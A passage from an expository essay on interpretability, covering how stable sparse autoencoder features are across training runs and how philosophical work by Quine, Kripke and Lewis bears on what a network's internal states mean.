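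Earlier researchers had seen little dependence on the seed, for instance in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Paulo and Belrose point out that those researchers used smaller dictionaries and non-TopK autoencoders. In their own experiments, overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones.

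In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear across runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

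The unstable features also lay in a part of activation space with fewer dimensions, and different runs found much the same part. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of the 20 directions can be combined to reach the same point in the plane, so the runs found the same plane but different directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

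Some concepts may not correspond to separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B's states for the days of the week form a loop. When they moved a state gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. An autoencoder can describe such a loop with a few directions that span it, or with many features that are each active on one stretch of it. When the features each cover one stretch, autoencoders trained from different random seeds can divide the loop at different points without either division being wrong. In practice, the autoencoders produced a mixture of both kinds of description. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the basic units of interpretability should include whole shapes like the loop.

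*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic figure, a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. This is the average similarity of paired features, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues also found TopK autoencoders more consistent than those with an L1 penalty, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. One reason may be that Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found L1 autoencoders more consistent. Only 0.3% of their L1 features were unstable, but the L1 reconstructions accounted for 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89%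 for TopK.

### Larger dictionaries and finer features

The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. As dictionaries grow, features often split. In one early study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its units have no smaller parts. They tested for completeness by copying features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstructions improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

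Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features aren't always atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary, to describe each one as a sum of a few new directions. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The researchers also chose its size, 2,304 features, so its parts may not be atomic either.

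### Random networks and random features

A feature may seem real because it is easy to describe. To measure how easily a feature can be described, researchers have a language model write a description from examples of text that activate the feature. They then test whether a model can use the description to identify where the feature is active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for Pythia models and for copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights. The gap was wider in small models. In a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise, the scores were close to chance.

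A random network still carries information about which words are in its input, so an autoencoder can find features in it that respond to particular words, and such features are easy to describe. The trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers than in earlier ones, but the random models' features did not, and the scores don't measure this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders, on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

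These directions weren't entirely random, though. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in activations instead of 85%. Learning good directions therefore matters, even though it barely affects some standard scores.

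Comparing autoencoders trained from different random seeds is a better test than checking whether their features have convincing descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although many of the features still had convincing descriptions.

### What can be recovered in theory

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied a related problem, which is how to recover the *latent variables* behind some data, such as the position and colour of the objects in a set of pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from the data alone, without further assumptions. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent variables that both follow the standard bell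 curve, and let

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If one program can draw a picture from z₁ and z₂, another can draw the same picture from u₁ and u₂, so no one can tell from any number of pictures which pair produced them. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent continuous variables. Each such set has infinitely many alternatives in which every variable depends on all the original ones.

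Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests that the task may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that favours the right answer and researchers can use labels or build in assumptions.

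A language model learns from a task, predicting the next token, and this narrows the possibilities. In its last step, the model has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If we choose any token y₀ for comparison, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = log[p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)].

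The right-hand side depends only on the model's output. Suppose f(x) has d entries. If we can find d tokens whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, we have d equations that determine f(x). Write them as Gf(x), where the rows of G are these vectors. For a second model with the same number of dimensions and the same output probabilities, the corresponding G′f′(x) must be equal to Gf(x), so

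f(x) = G⁻¹G′f′(x).

The final states of the two models therefore differ only by a linear transformation, which is reversible if the states also span all d dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to models with different numbers of dimensions by comparing only the parts of the vectors that affect the output.

Some of the theorem's conditions are realistic. Standard language models have the required last step, and anyone with the weights can check whether the token vectors are independent. But the theorem also requires two models to give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and separately trained models don't. The result covers only the last layer. A linear transformation can still turn any basis in the table above into any other.

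*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) describes a similar theorem for networks that classify pictures. If latent variables generate the pictures in a certain way and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network's states are a linear function of those variables. However, the theorem assumes that the states have as many dimensions as there are latent variables, and under superposition they have fewer.

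Sparsity can remove the remaining freedom in the activations. Suppose every state uses at most k features from a known dictionary. If two different lists of activations gave the same state, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that equals zero. The description is therefore unique if every set of at most 2k directions is linearly independent. The directions (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) satisfy this when k is 1 but not when k is 2, which is why the blue square had two descriptions.

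Song and colleagues use a theorem for the harder case in which the dictionary is unknown. If two dictionaries both give unique descriptions and exactly reconstruct a suitably varied set of states, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. For m features used k at a time, the theorem uses k × C(m, k)² states, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. That is 940,800 states for 16 features used three at a time, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features used 64 at a time, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000 states.

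TopK autoencoders use at most k features, but their reconstructions aren't exact, and nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary. The number of dimensions may not be an obstacle. Klindt and colleagues cite a result that recovery requires more than about K log(N/K) dimensions, ignoring a constant factor, when K out of N features are active. If 64 out of 131,000 features are active at once in Llama 3 8B, the minimum is about 490 dimensions, and the model's states have 4,096. But nobody knows the true values of K and N, or whether the model's states are sparse sums of features.

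### A useful decomposition or true units

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They found that dictionaries overlapped less as they grew, whereas they should overlap more if they were approaching one true list of features. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits their task. On this view, a dictionary is like a division of a country into postal districts, which can be good or bad for a purpose but not true or false. If this is right, there is no single complete list of a model's features that researchers could check to make sure none is used for lying.

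Others think true units exist and present methods recover them imperfectly. Klindt and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's encoder is too simple to find the best sparse description of every state, even when a unique one exists, and that more complex encoders do better. Experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, support this view. In the most realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, with 3,200 true features, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Disagreement between dictionaries is weak evidence against true units, because dictionaries can disagree even when such units exist. Song and colleagues gave autoencoders room for 160 features when there were only 80. Each dictionary matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other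 with only 0.77.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are real either. All the runs in an experiment have the same training objective, and if that objective favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", every seed may produce the composite. The half of GPT-2's features that is stable across seeds could include many such composites.

Researchers can avoid some of the dispute by making claims about the planes and loops that different dictionaries share. To show that a particular direction is a unit, they would need evidence from the network's own computation, for example that a later layer responds to that direction separately from nearby directions.

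## Whether there is a fact about what an internal state means

Researchers can agree on how to divide a network into parts and how those parts affect one another, but still disagree about what one part means. One interpretation may be correct even though the evidence doesn't show which. Or there may be no fact that makes one interpretation correct rather than another, which is called *indeterminacy*.

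Nobody will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but he either did or he didn't, so the evidence merely underdetermines the answer. By contrast, two surveyors who have measured every slope of a mountain may still disagree by 100 metres about where it ends and the valley begins. More measurements won't settle the disagreement, because nothing about the mountain makes one line its true edge.

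A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* makes the distinction precise. Two accounts are *physically equivalent* if they are compatible with the same arrangements of the basic states posited in physics, whatever those are. If two incompatible accounts fit the same possible evidence but are not physically equivalent, the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. If they are also physically equivalent, then on Quine's view the choice is indeterminate, since he thought every fact was ultimately physical. Quine considered the choice between rival scientific theories underdetermined and the choice between rival translations indeterminate.

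### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist who has to learn a language with no dictionary or interpreter. He calls this *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist later asks "Gavagai?" in various situations, and finds that people agree when a rabbit is present and disagree when none is.

"Gavagai" may refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to a part and a stage of one.

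The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the translation, because an ear is not a foot, but this depends on how the linguist translates "is the same as". If the native phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a yes fits "rabbit part" just as well. Quine thought a linguist could make up for an odd translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of the words for identity, plurals and so on.

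He found a real example in Japanese, which puts a word called a classifier between a number and a noun. A phrase about five oxen may contain a word for "ox" and a form of "five" used for animals, or it may contain a word for "cattle" and a classifier that works like "head of" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means the same either way, so no conversation about oxen would show which analysis is right.

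More evidence can settle some doubts about what a word refers to. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares "gavagai" with a well-known image classifier that applied the label "wolf" to snow, because the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. The classifier's problem was transient underdetermination, since a picture of a wolf on grass separates the wolf from the snow. But no picture separates a rabbit from its undetached parts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use "gavagai" to raise a question closer to Quine's, whether a chatbot that uses English words fluently means by them what people mean.

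Quine later gave a general recipe for such reinterpretations, the *proxy function*, which pairs each thing with a different thing, its proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of what it used to refer to, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. For example, each thing's proxy could be the universe minus that thing. "Harry" then refers to the universe minus Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that is the universe minus a single tall thing. "Harry is tall" is still true exactly when Harry is tall. People would accept the sentence in the same circumstances as before, so how they use whole sentences doesn't favour the usual interpretation.

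Most people still feel that their own words refer to rabbits and to Harry. Quine thought this feeling came from a bad picture of language. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him comparing that picture to "a museum in which the exhibits are meanings and the words are labels".

### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had found no problem peculiar to language. He argued that Quine's thesis rested on an implausible theory of how children learn to speak, in which they start with little more than a sense of which things look or sound alike and pick up the rest through conditioning (Hornstein 1998, *Noam Chomsky*). Without this assumption, Chomsky said, Quine had shown only that theories of language go beyond the evidence, as all theories do. He thought this was no more a problem for linguistics than for physics.

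In *Replies* (1968–69), Quine accepted much of the comparison. Incompatible theories of physics can fit all possible observations, and incompatible translation manuals can fit everything that speakers would ever say. But if we accepted our current physics and added every truth about nature, known and unknown, past and future, Quine said that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even all this truth". A linguist choosing between equally good manuals has no fact to get wrong, unlike a physicist choosing between theories.

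In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) argued that the physical facts can fail to determine which theory a speaker believes. Suppose that A and B are incompatible physical theories that agree about every possible observation, and that we have adopted A. We now meet a foreign physicist and match her reports of observations with ours. We may be able to translate her theory as either A or B, using roundabout phrases in different places. We can't decide between the translations by showing her a new experiment, because A and B predict the same result. Asking her won't help either, because her answer will be in the language we are trying to translate. And we have already settled what the physical world is like by adopting A, so no further physical facts can determine which theory she believes.

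Quine added that this was not a matter of hidden facts about her brain. Some mental differences may correspond to physical ones, but we can't assume that every difference we can put into words does. He also said that his rabbit example showed at most that the reference of a *term* is open, since the one-word sentence "Gavagai" still has a single good translation.

The argument has two weak points. First, it depends on pairs of rival theories like A and B, and physicists have few convincing examples. Quine accepted that anyone who finds such rivals only in the most speculative physics need accept indeterminacy only in translations of that physics. Second, the argument relies on his claim that nothing in the physicist's brain favours either translation. He gave no evidence for this, and nobody could have checked it in 1970.

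Quine raised a similar puzzle about grammar, asking what would show which of two systems of rules guides a speaker if both allow exactly the same sentences. For a neural network, researchers can often answer this kind of question by swapping activations, because two algorithms with the same outputs may lead to different results after the swap. Chomsky's comparison with physics therefore looks right for questions about rules and mechanisms. Questions about meaning are harder, as a small network shows.

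### Which token means "one"

One example is a network that adds modulo 5, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by five. We can write its five tokens as shapes to avoid prejudging what they mean. The table gives two readings.

| Token | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| ○ | 0 | 0 |
| △ | 1 | 2 |
| □ | 2 | 4 |
| ◇ | 3 | 1 |
| ☆ | 4 | 3 |

When the inputs are △ and ◇, the output is ☆. This is 1 + 3 = 4 on the first reading and 2 + 1 = 3 on the second. Both sums are correct, and so are the other 24 sums on each reading.

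The second reading multiplies every number in the first by 2. For any prime p, multiplying by a fixed number k preserves all the sums modulo p, because k(a + b) = ka + kb. If k isn't zero, different numbers also stay different, since k(a − b) is a multiple of p only if a − b is. This gives p − 1 readings that fit, counting the original. There are no others, because every number is a sum of ones, so choosing the number for △ fixes the rest. An adder modulo 113 therefore has 112 readings. They all assign zero to the same token, the only one that leaves the others unchanged when added to them, but they differ in which token they assign to one.

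Looking inside the network doesn't help much in choosing between the two readings. Such networks arrange the numbers on circles that follow different orders, so ○ may sit next to △ on one circle and next to □ on another. Even with a single circle, someone would have to explain why the token next to zero must mean one, since a circle can just as well be numbered in steps of two. Swaps and ablations don't help much either, because each one ends in some token, and both readings assign that token a number.

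A network that did more would leave less room for rival readings. Suppose it can also multiply, so that □ and □ give ☆. The first reading makes this 2 × 2 = 4, which is right. The second makes it 4 × 4 = 3, which is wrong, because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. A defender of the second reading can still say that the network multiplies the two numbers together and then multiplies the result by 3. That gives 48, which does leave a remainder of 3, and the same rule works for every other pair. This is a proxy function, since it reinterprets the operation along with the numbers. The second reading was as simple as the first when the network only added, but now it needs an operation that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

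People might determine what the tokens mean by using them. Chalmers gives the standard view that "+" means addition because of how a community uses it. Suppose someone builds the modulo-5 network into a machine that counts the coins in two trays, turns each count into a token, and pays out the remainder when the total is divided by five. If one coin produces △ and ☆ makes the machine pay out four coins, then △ means one and ☆ means four. But someone else could install an identical copy of the network in a machine that matches tokens to numbers of coins differently, so that one coin produces ◇ and two coins produce △. That machine would also pay out the right number every time, but in it △ would mean two.

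So use can settle what an internal state means, but the deciding fact is in the wiring outside the network, as it was for the network that was moved from a car to a greenhouse.

Quine would say that even the machine's wiring determines less about what its states mean than it seems to, because we can use a proxy function to reinterpret "one", "coin" and every other word in the description of the machine. His practical advice was to take our own language at face value without interpreting it further, which a technician repairing the machine will do anyway.

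### Plus and quus

The coin machine shows what its tokens mean for the sums it can do. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Saul Kripke asks about sums that nobody has done. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

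All your past sums fit both rules. You may say that you were following instructions, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can give "count" a similarly twisted meaning. You may also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to read in a lifetime, and that they include mistakes, since a person who tends to forget to carry is disposed to give wrong answers but still means plus. The sceptic claims that even someone who knew everything about your past and your mind would find no fact that made 125 the right answer, so the problem is not a lack of evidence.

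The modulo-5 network has only five input tokens, so there are 25 possible pairs of inputs, and researchers can run them all. The rule "add modulo 5" fits the network, and so does a rule that adds modulo 5 for numbers up to four and gives 0 for anything larger. Since nobody could ever give this network a larger number, it seems best to say only that it computes the table of 25 results.

That answer is less satisfying for a language model, because people can type in longer and longer numbers. Running the model on 68 + 57 rules out quus, but not a similar rule that differs from addition only for numbers too long for the model to take in. Mistakes raise a further problem. Suppose a model adds numbers correctly up to 20 digits and then begins to lose carries. Every run fits both the description that it adds but makes errors on long numbers and the description that it computes, without error, a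 different function defined by its actual outputs.

Researchers who look inside the model may have good reason to prefer one interpretation. If they find that it adds two digits and a carry at every position, and that its errors occur because the carry signal fades over long distances, they can naturally call it a flawed adder. They could test this explanation by strengthening the signal and seeing whether the errors go away. If they instead find a store of memorised sums, they have much less reason to credit the model with a rule that extends beyond those sums.

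Kripke discussed machines and would not have accepted this as a complete answer. A gear can slip or a wire can melt, but we can call that a malfunction only by appealing to what the designer wanted the machine to do. The problem is worse for a trained network, because nobody designed its steps. Its developers chose to reward correct sums, which gives some basis for calling a wrong sum an error, but none for saying which internal step should have gone differently.

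Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests that what a state means depends on what it does in other things of the same kind. A hardware state in a mass-produced calculator counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If a defect makes the state do something different in one calculator, Lewis says it still stands for the same number.

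A network's kind is hard to identify. All copies of a file have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so none is defective compared with the rest. Networks trained from other random seeds may have no matching state. Lewis expected such cases, and said that meaning is indeterminate to the extent that the choice of kind is unclear and affects the interpretation.

### Interpreting Karl from the physical facts

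The calculator was an addition to a larger theory. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything physical about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. We know where each of his particles is and has been, what light and sound reach him, and what he would do in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

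The philosopher Donald Davidson had posed a narrower version in which the interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, in particular which sentences Karl accepts as true. This evidence doesn't separate what Karl believes from what his words mean. If he looks at a clear sky and says "It's raining", he may have a false belief or he may use the words differently from us. Davidson proposed assuming that Karl is right about most things and looking for meanings that make most of the sentences he accepts true. Lewis thought this relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour and the evidence he has encountered, and then use them to work out what his words mean.

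Lewis proposed six principles that any interpretation should satisfy as far as possible. *Charity* requires that Karl believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life. *Rationalization* requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern language. They require that Karl and his neighbours normally try to speak truthfully, that a finite and fairly simple set of rules give his sentences their meanings, that what he is disposed to say normally show what he believes, and that his beliefs stay the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

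Suppose Karl takes an umbrella when he goes out. He may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may want to get soaked and think that umbrellas attract rain. Either would give him a reason to take the umbrella, so *Rationalization* allows both, but *Charity* rules out the second unless something in his life would have led us to the same odd belief. *Rationalization* does rule out some theories, such as the theory that Tom, who accepts every offer of cake, hates cake and always does what he likes least.

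Lewis did not think that the principles would always leave one answer, and he distinguished three ways in which they could fail to:

- The meanings of whole sentences may not determine the meanings of the words in them. He thought Quine's examples made this hopeless to deny.
- No interpretation may satisfy every principle, and different compromises may be equally good. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.
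- Two interpretations may satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true.

He refused to accept the last of these and stated his position as a credo: if you prove that it could happen under the known principles, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

### A network with nothing hidden

Chalmers poses the same problem for AI. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts. What Chalmers calls *computational* interpretation starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The aim is to work out the system's beliefs and goals, or states that play a similar part if it has no mind. In Chalmers's example, a running log for a chess program might record that the program has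 the goal of winning, assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, forms the goal of moving there, and then moves.

Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task. Chalmers attributes this largely to our ignorance of Karl's brain, and notes that researchers can know nearly everything about how an AI system computes. That makes a network much closer to the case Lewis could only imagine. Lewis himself gave another reason. His question about Karl's beliefs was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out what they are.

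Someone who had every number in a network would still need a principle for working out what the network believes. Chalmers says that philosophers have no complete theory of this kind, and that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave its meaning partly open. He also mentions a limit on the computational facts themselves, since no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

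If two interpretations of Karl seem equally good, a defender of one can still hope that neuroscientists will discover something in his brain that supports it. With complete access to a network, nobody can hope for such a discovery when two interpretations agree on every run and intervention. Either no fact decides between them, or the deciding fact lies outside the network or in a principle of interpretation that nobody has stated yet.

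A network's files also leave out things that Lewis included. His physical facts covered Karl's whole history and everything that reached Karl's senses, whereas the modulo-5 network's files don't record which coin machine the network is in. Lewis also drew his principles from common sense about people. Under *Charity*, we ask what we would have believed in Karl's place, but it is unclear what any of us would believe after a life of reading trillions of words. *Rationalization* may apply better to networks. Chalmers thinks that acting on one's beliefs to get what one wants is probably part of having beliefs and desires at all, so any system that has them should do this to some extent.

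### One best interpretation or several

People who think there is usually a best interpretation can also appeal to how natural the candidate meanings are. At the end of "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), which he cites in *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis argues that some properties are more *natural* than others and that words and thoughts are about natural ones where possible. Being a rabbit is more natural than being the universe minus a rabbit, and addition is more natural than quus. On this view, you meant plus because plus fits your behaviour and is more natural than its rivals, and no further fact in your head has to pick it out.

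A critic can ask why the most natural interpretation should be the right one, instead of the second most natural. If the answer is that this is what we mean by "meaning", then other people could define the word differently without making a mistake. The best reply is probably that we interpret people to explain and predict what they do, and contrived properties are of little use for that. A psychologist who described Karl as fond of the universe minus cake would have to translate that description back into one about cake before making any prediction.

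Naturalness rules out quus and the odd operation needed to make the second reading of multiplication work, but it can't decide between the two readings of the modulo-5 adder. Both use the same five numbers and ordinary addition, and multiplying by 2 turns one into the other, so neither is more natural. Rationality doesn't help either, because the network adds correctly under both. Without facts about how people use the tokens, several readings remain possible.

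Quine's side says that nothing is missing in such a case, but this doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. The token ○ can't mean one if the sums are to be correct, and most translations of "gavagai" are plainly wrong. Moore points out that if a word denotes rabbits, it is a fact that it does, because it would not have denoted rabbits if people had used it differently. But on Quine's view, there is no answer to why we should say that it denotes rabbits *as opposed to* what an equally good rival scheme says.

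Davidson compared this to measuring temperature. The same afternoon is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody wonders which number is the real temperature. The comparison works well for the adder, because anyone can convert one reading into the other by multiplying by 2. It works less well for Quine's foreign physicist, since A and B are incompatible accounts of the world, and it seems odd that there is no fact about which she believes. Many philosophers take cases like hers as a reason to doubt the argument. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Nick Bostrom takes a middle position, that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that there probably isn't much of it.

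Lewis suggested two policies for when several interpretations of a person, Karl, tie for best. We can attribute to Karl only what all of them agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them attributes to him. The cautious policy resembles the economists' practice of reporting every value that fits the data. When you weigh yourself while holding your cat, though, the scale shows only the total, but you each have a definite weight. If the token's meaning is indeterminate, there is no such definite value, and the range of readings is all there is to report.

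Perfect ties like the adder's may be rare in large language models, which do so many things that few relabellings would fit all of them. Lewis's compulsive thief is probably a closer analogy. Suppose a state matches the truth on questions about chemistry and popular belief on questions about history. It could be described as representing truth or as representing common opinion, and each description fits most cases and fails in others. Researchers could know exactly when the state is active and what it does, and there might still be no answer to whether it represents truth badly or opinion badly. Someone who wants to use the state to detect falsehoods doesn't need that answer, because it is still a fact that the state will be misleading about history.

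## What evidence connects an internal state to something in the world

In the coin machine, the wiring determined what the modulo-5 network's tokens meant. Most networks lack such a simple connection to the world. An image classifier receives pixels and a chatbot receives text, so anyone who says a state inside one of them represents cats has to explain what connects that state to cats. Philosophers have proposed four main answers: the information the state carries, what the rest of the system does with it, the function it acquired through selection or training, and the structure it shares with something outside the system. Many theories combine several of these.

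### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this with *mutual information*,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Smoke carries information about fire because people who see smoke are less uncertain about whether there is a fire.

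Suppose a classifier has a unit that is active for every cat, but also for small dogs photographed at dusk. Out of 100 pictures, 45 show cats, 5 show small dogs at dusk and 50 show other things. The unit is active for half of the pictures, so the uncertainty about whether it is active is 1 bit. Someone who knows which pictures show cats still has 0.24 bits of uncertainty, so "cat" and the unit share 0.76 bits of information. Someone who knows which pictures show a cat or a small dog at dusk has no uncertainty left, so "cat or small dog at dusk" shares the full 1 bit. If the unit represents whatever it carries the most information about, it represents "cat or small dog at dusk", and its response to the dogs is not an error.

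The earlier example of the dog and the horse in bad lighting raised the same difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. If a state's meaning were only the information it carries, the state could never be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this problem to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. If smoke means fire, there is a fire, but a person can say "fire" when there isn't one. The paper concerns tools that describe activations in words and check each description by reconstructing the activation from it. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description picks out the right activation, but it doesn't show that the activation is *about* what the description mentions.

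Researchers can rule out many possible meanings of an internal state by testing more inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, so it could mean "Golden Gate Bridge", but also "bridge" or "famous landmark". Templeton and colleagues found that it activated most strongly only when the input was about that particular bridge, which counts against the broader meanings. But no input can show whether the feature represents the bridge itself or only words and pictures about it, because words and pictures are all the model receives.

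### What the rest of the system does with a state

In a second theory, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. But a driver who uses the map to find a street isn't doing anything related to the ink, so the map represents streets, not ink.

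Interventions provide evidence that a network uses an internal state. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude steered every conversation towards the bridge and described its own physical form as the bridge. This rules out the possibility that the feature correlates with the bridge but has no effect on the output, like an extra unit with a weight of zero added to the AND network.

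Yetman's account doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a classifier opens a cat flap whenever one of its units is active, and the unit is active for cats and for small dogs at dusk. Swapping the unit's value opens or closes the flap whether the unit means "cat" or "cat or small dog at dusk", so the swap doesn't show which it means. Yetman also doesn't require correct representations to explain success, since someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round is still using it, and reliably gets lost. The account leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

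Suppose a state plays the role of "and" in a network's reasoning, so that the network goes from two claims to their combination and back. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this state expresses "and" only if the states it combines already have content. One possible reply is that all the states get their content together, from the whole pattern of roles. But the modulo-5 adder shows that a whole pattern can fit several assignments of content equally well.

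### What training selected a state to do

Theories that explain representation in terms of function, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, are designed to allow for error. A frog snaps its tongue at small black flying things. This habit survived because those things were usually flies, so when the frog catches something else, it has made a mistake. The habit also survived because flies are nutritious, which leaves open whether the frog's state represents flies or food.

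For a network, training can take the place of evolution. If training rewarded the classifier for answering "cat" only when there was a cat, its unit makes an error when it responds to a small dog at dusk. But if the people who labelled the pictures mistook those dogs for cats, training rewarded the unit's response to both, and its function may be to detect what the labellers would call a cat.

Williams (2025) gives a similar example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

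Williams argues that the answer depends on how developers trained the model. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text, and a false continuation counts as correct if the text contains it. In a common later stage, people compare the model's answers, and further training rewards answers like the ones they preferred. If they preferred accurate answers, there is a better case that the model's task is to get the facts right, although people can only reward what looks accurate to them.

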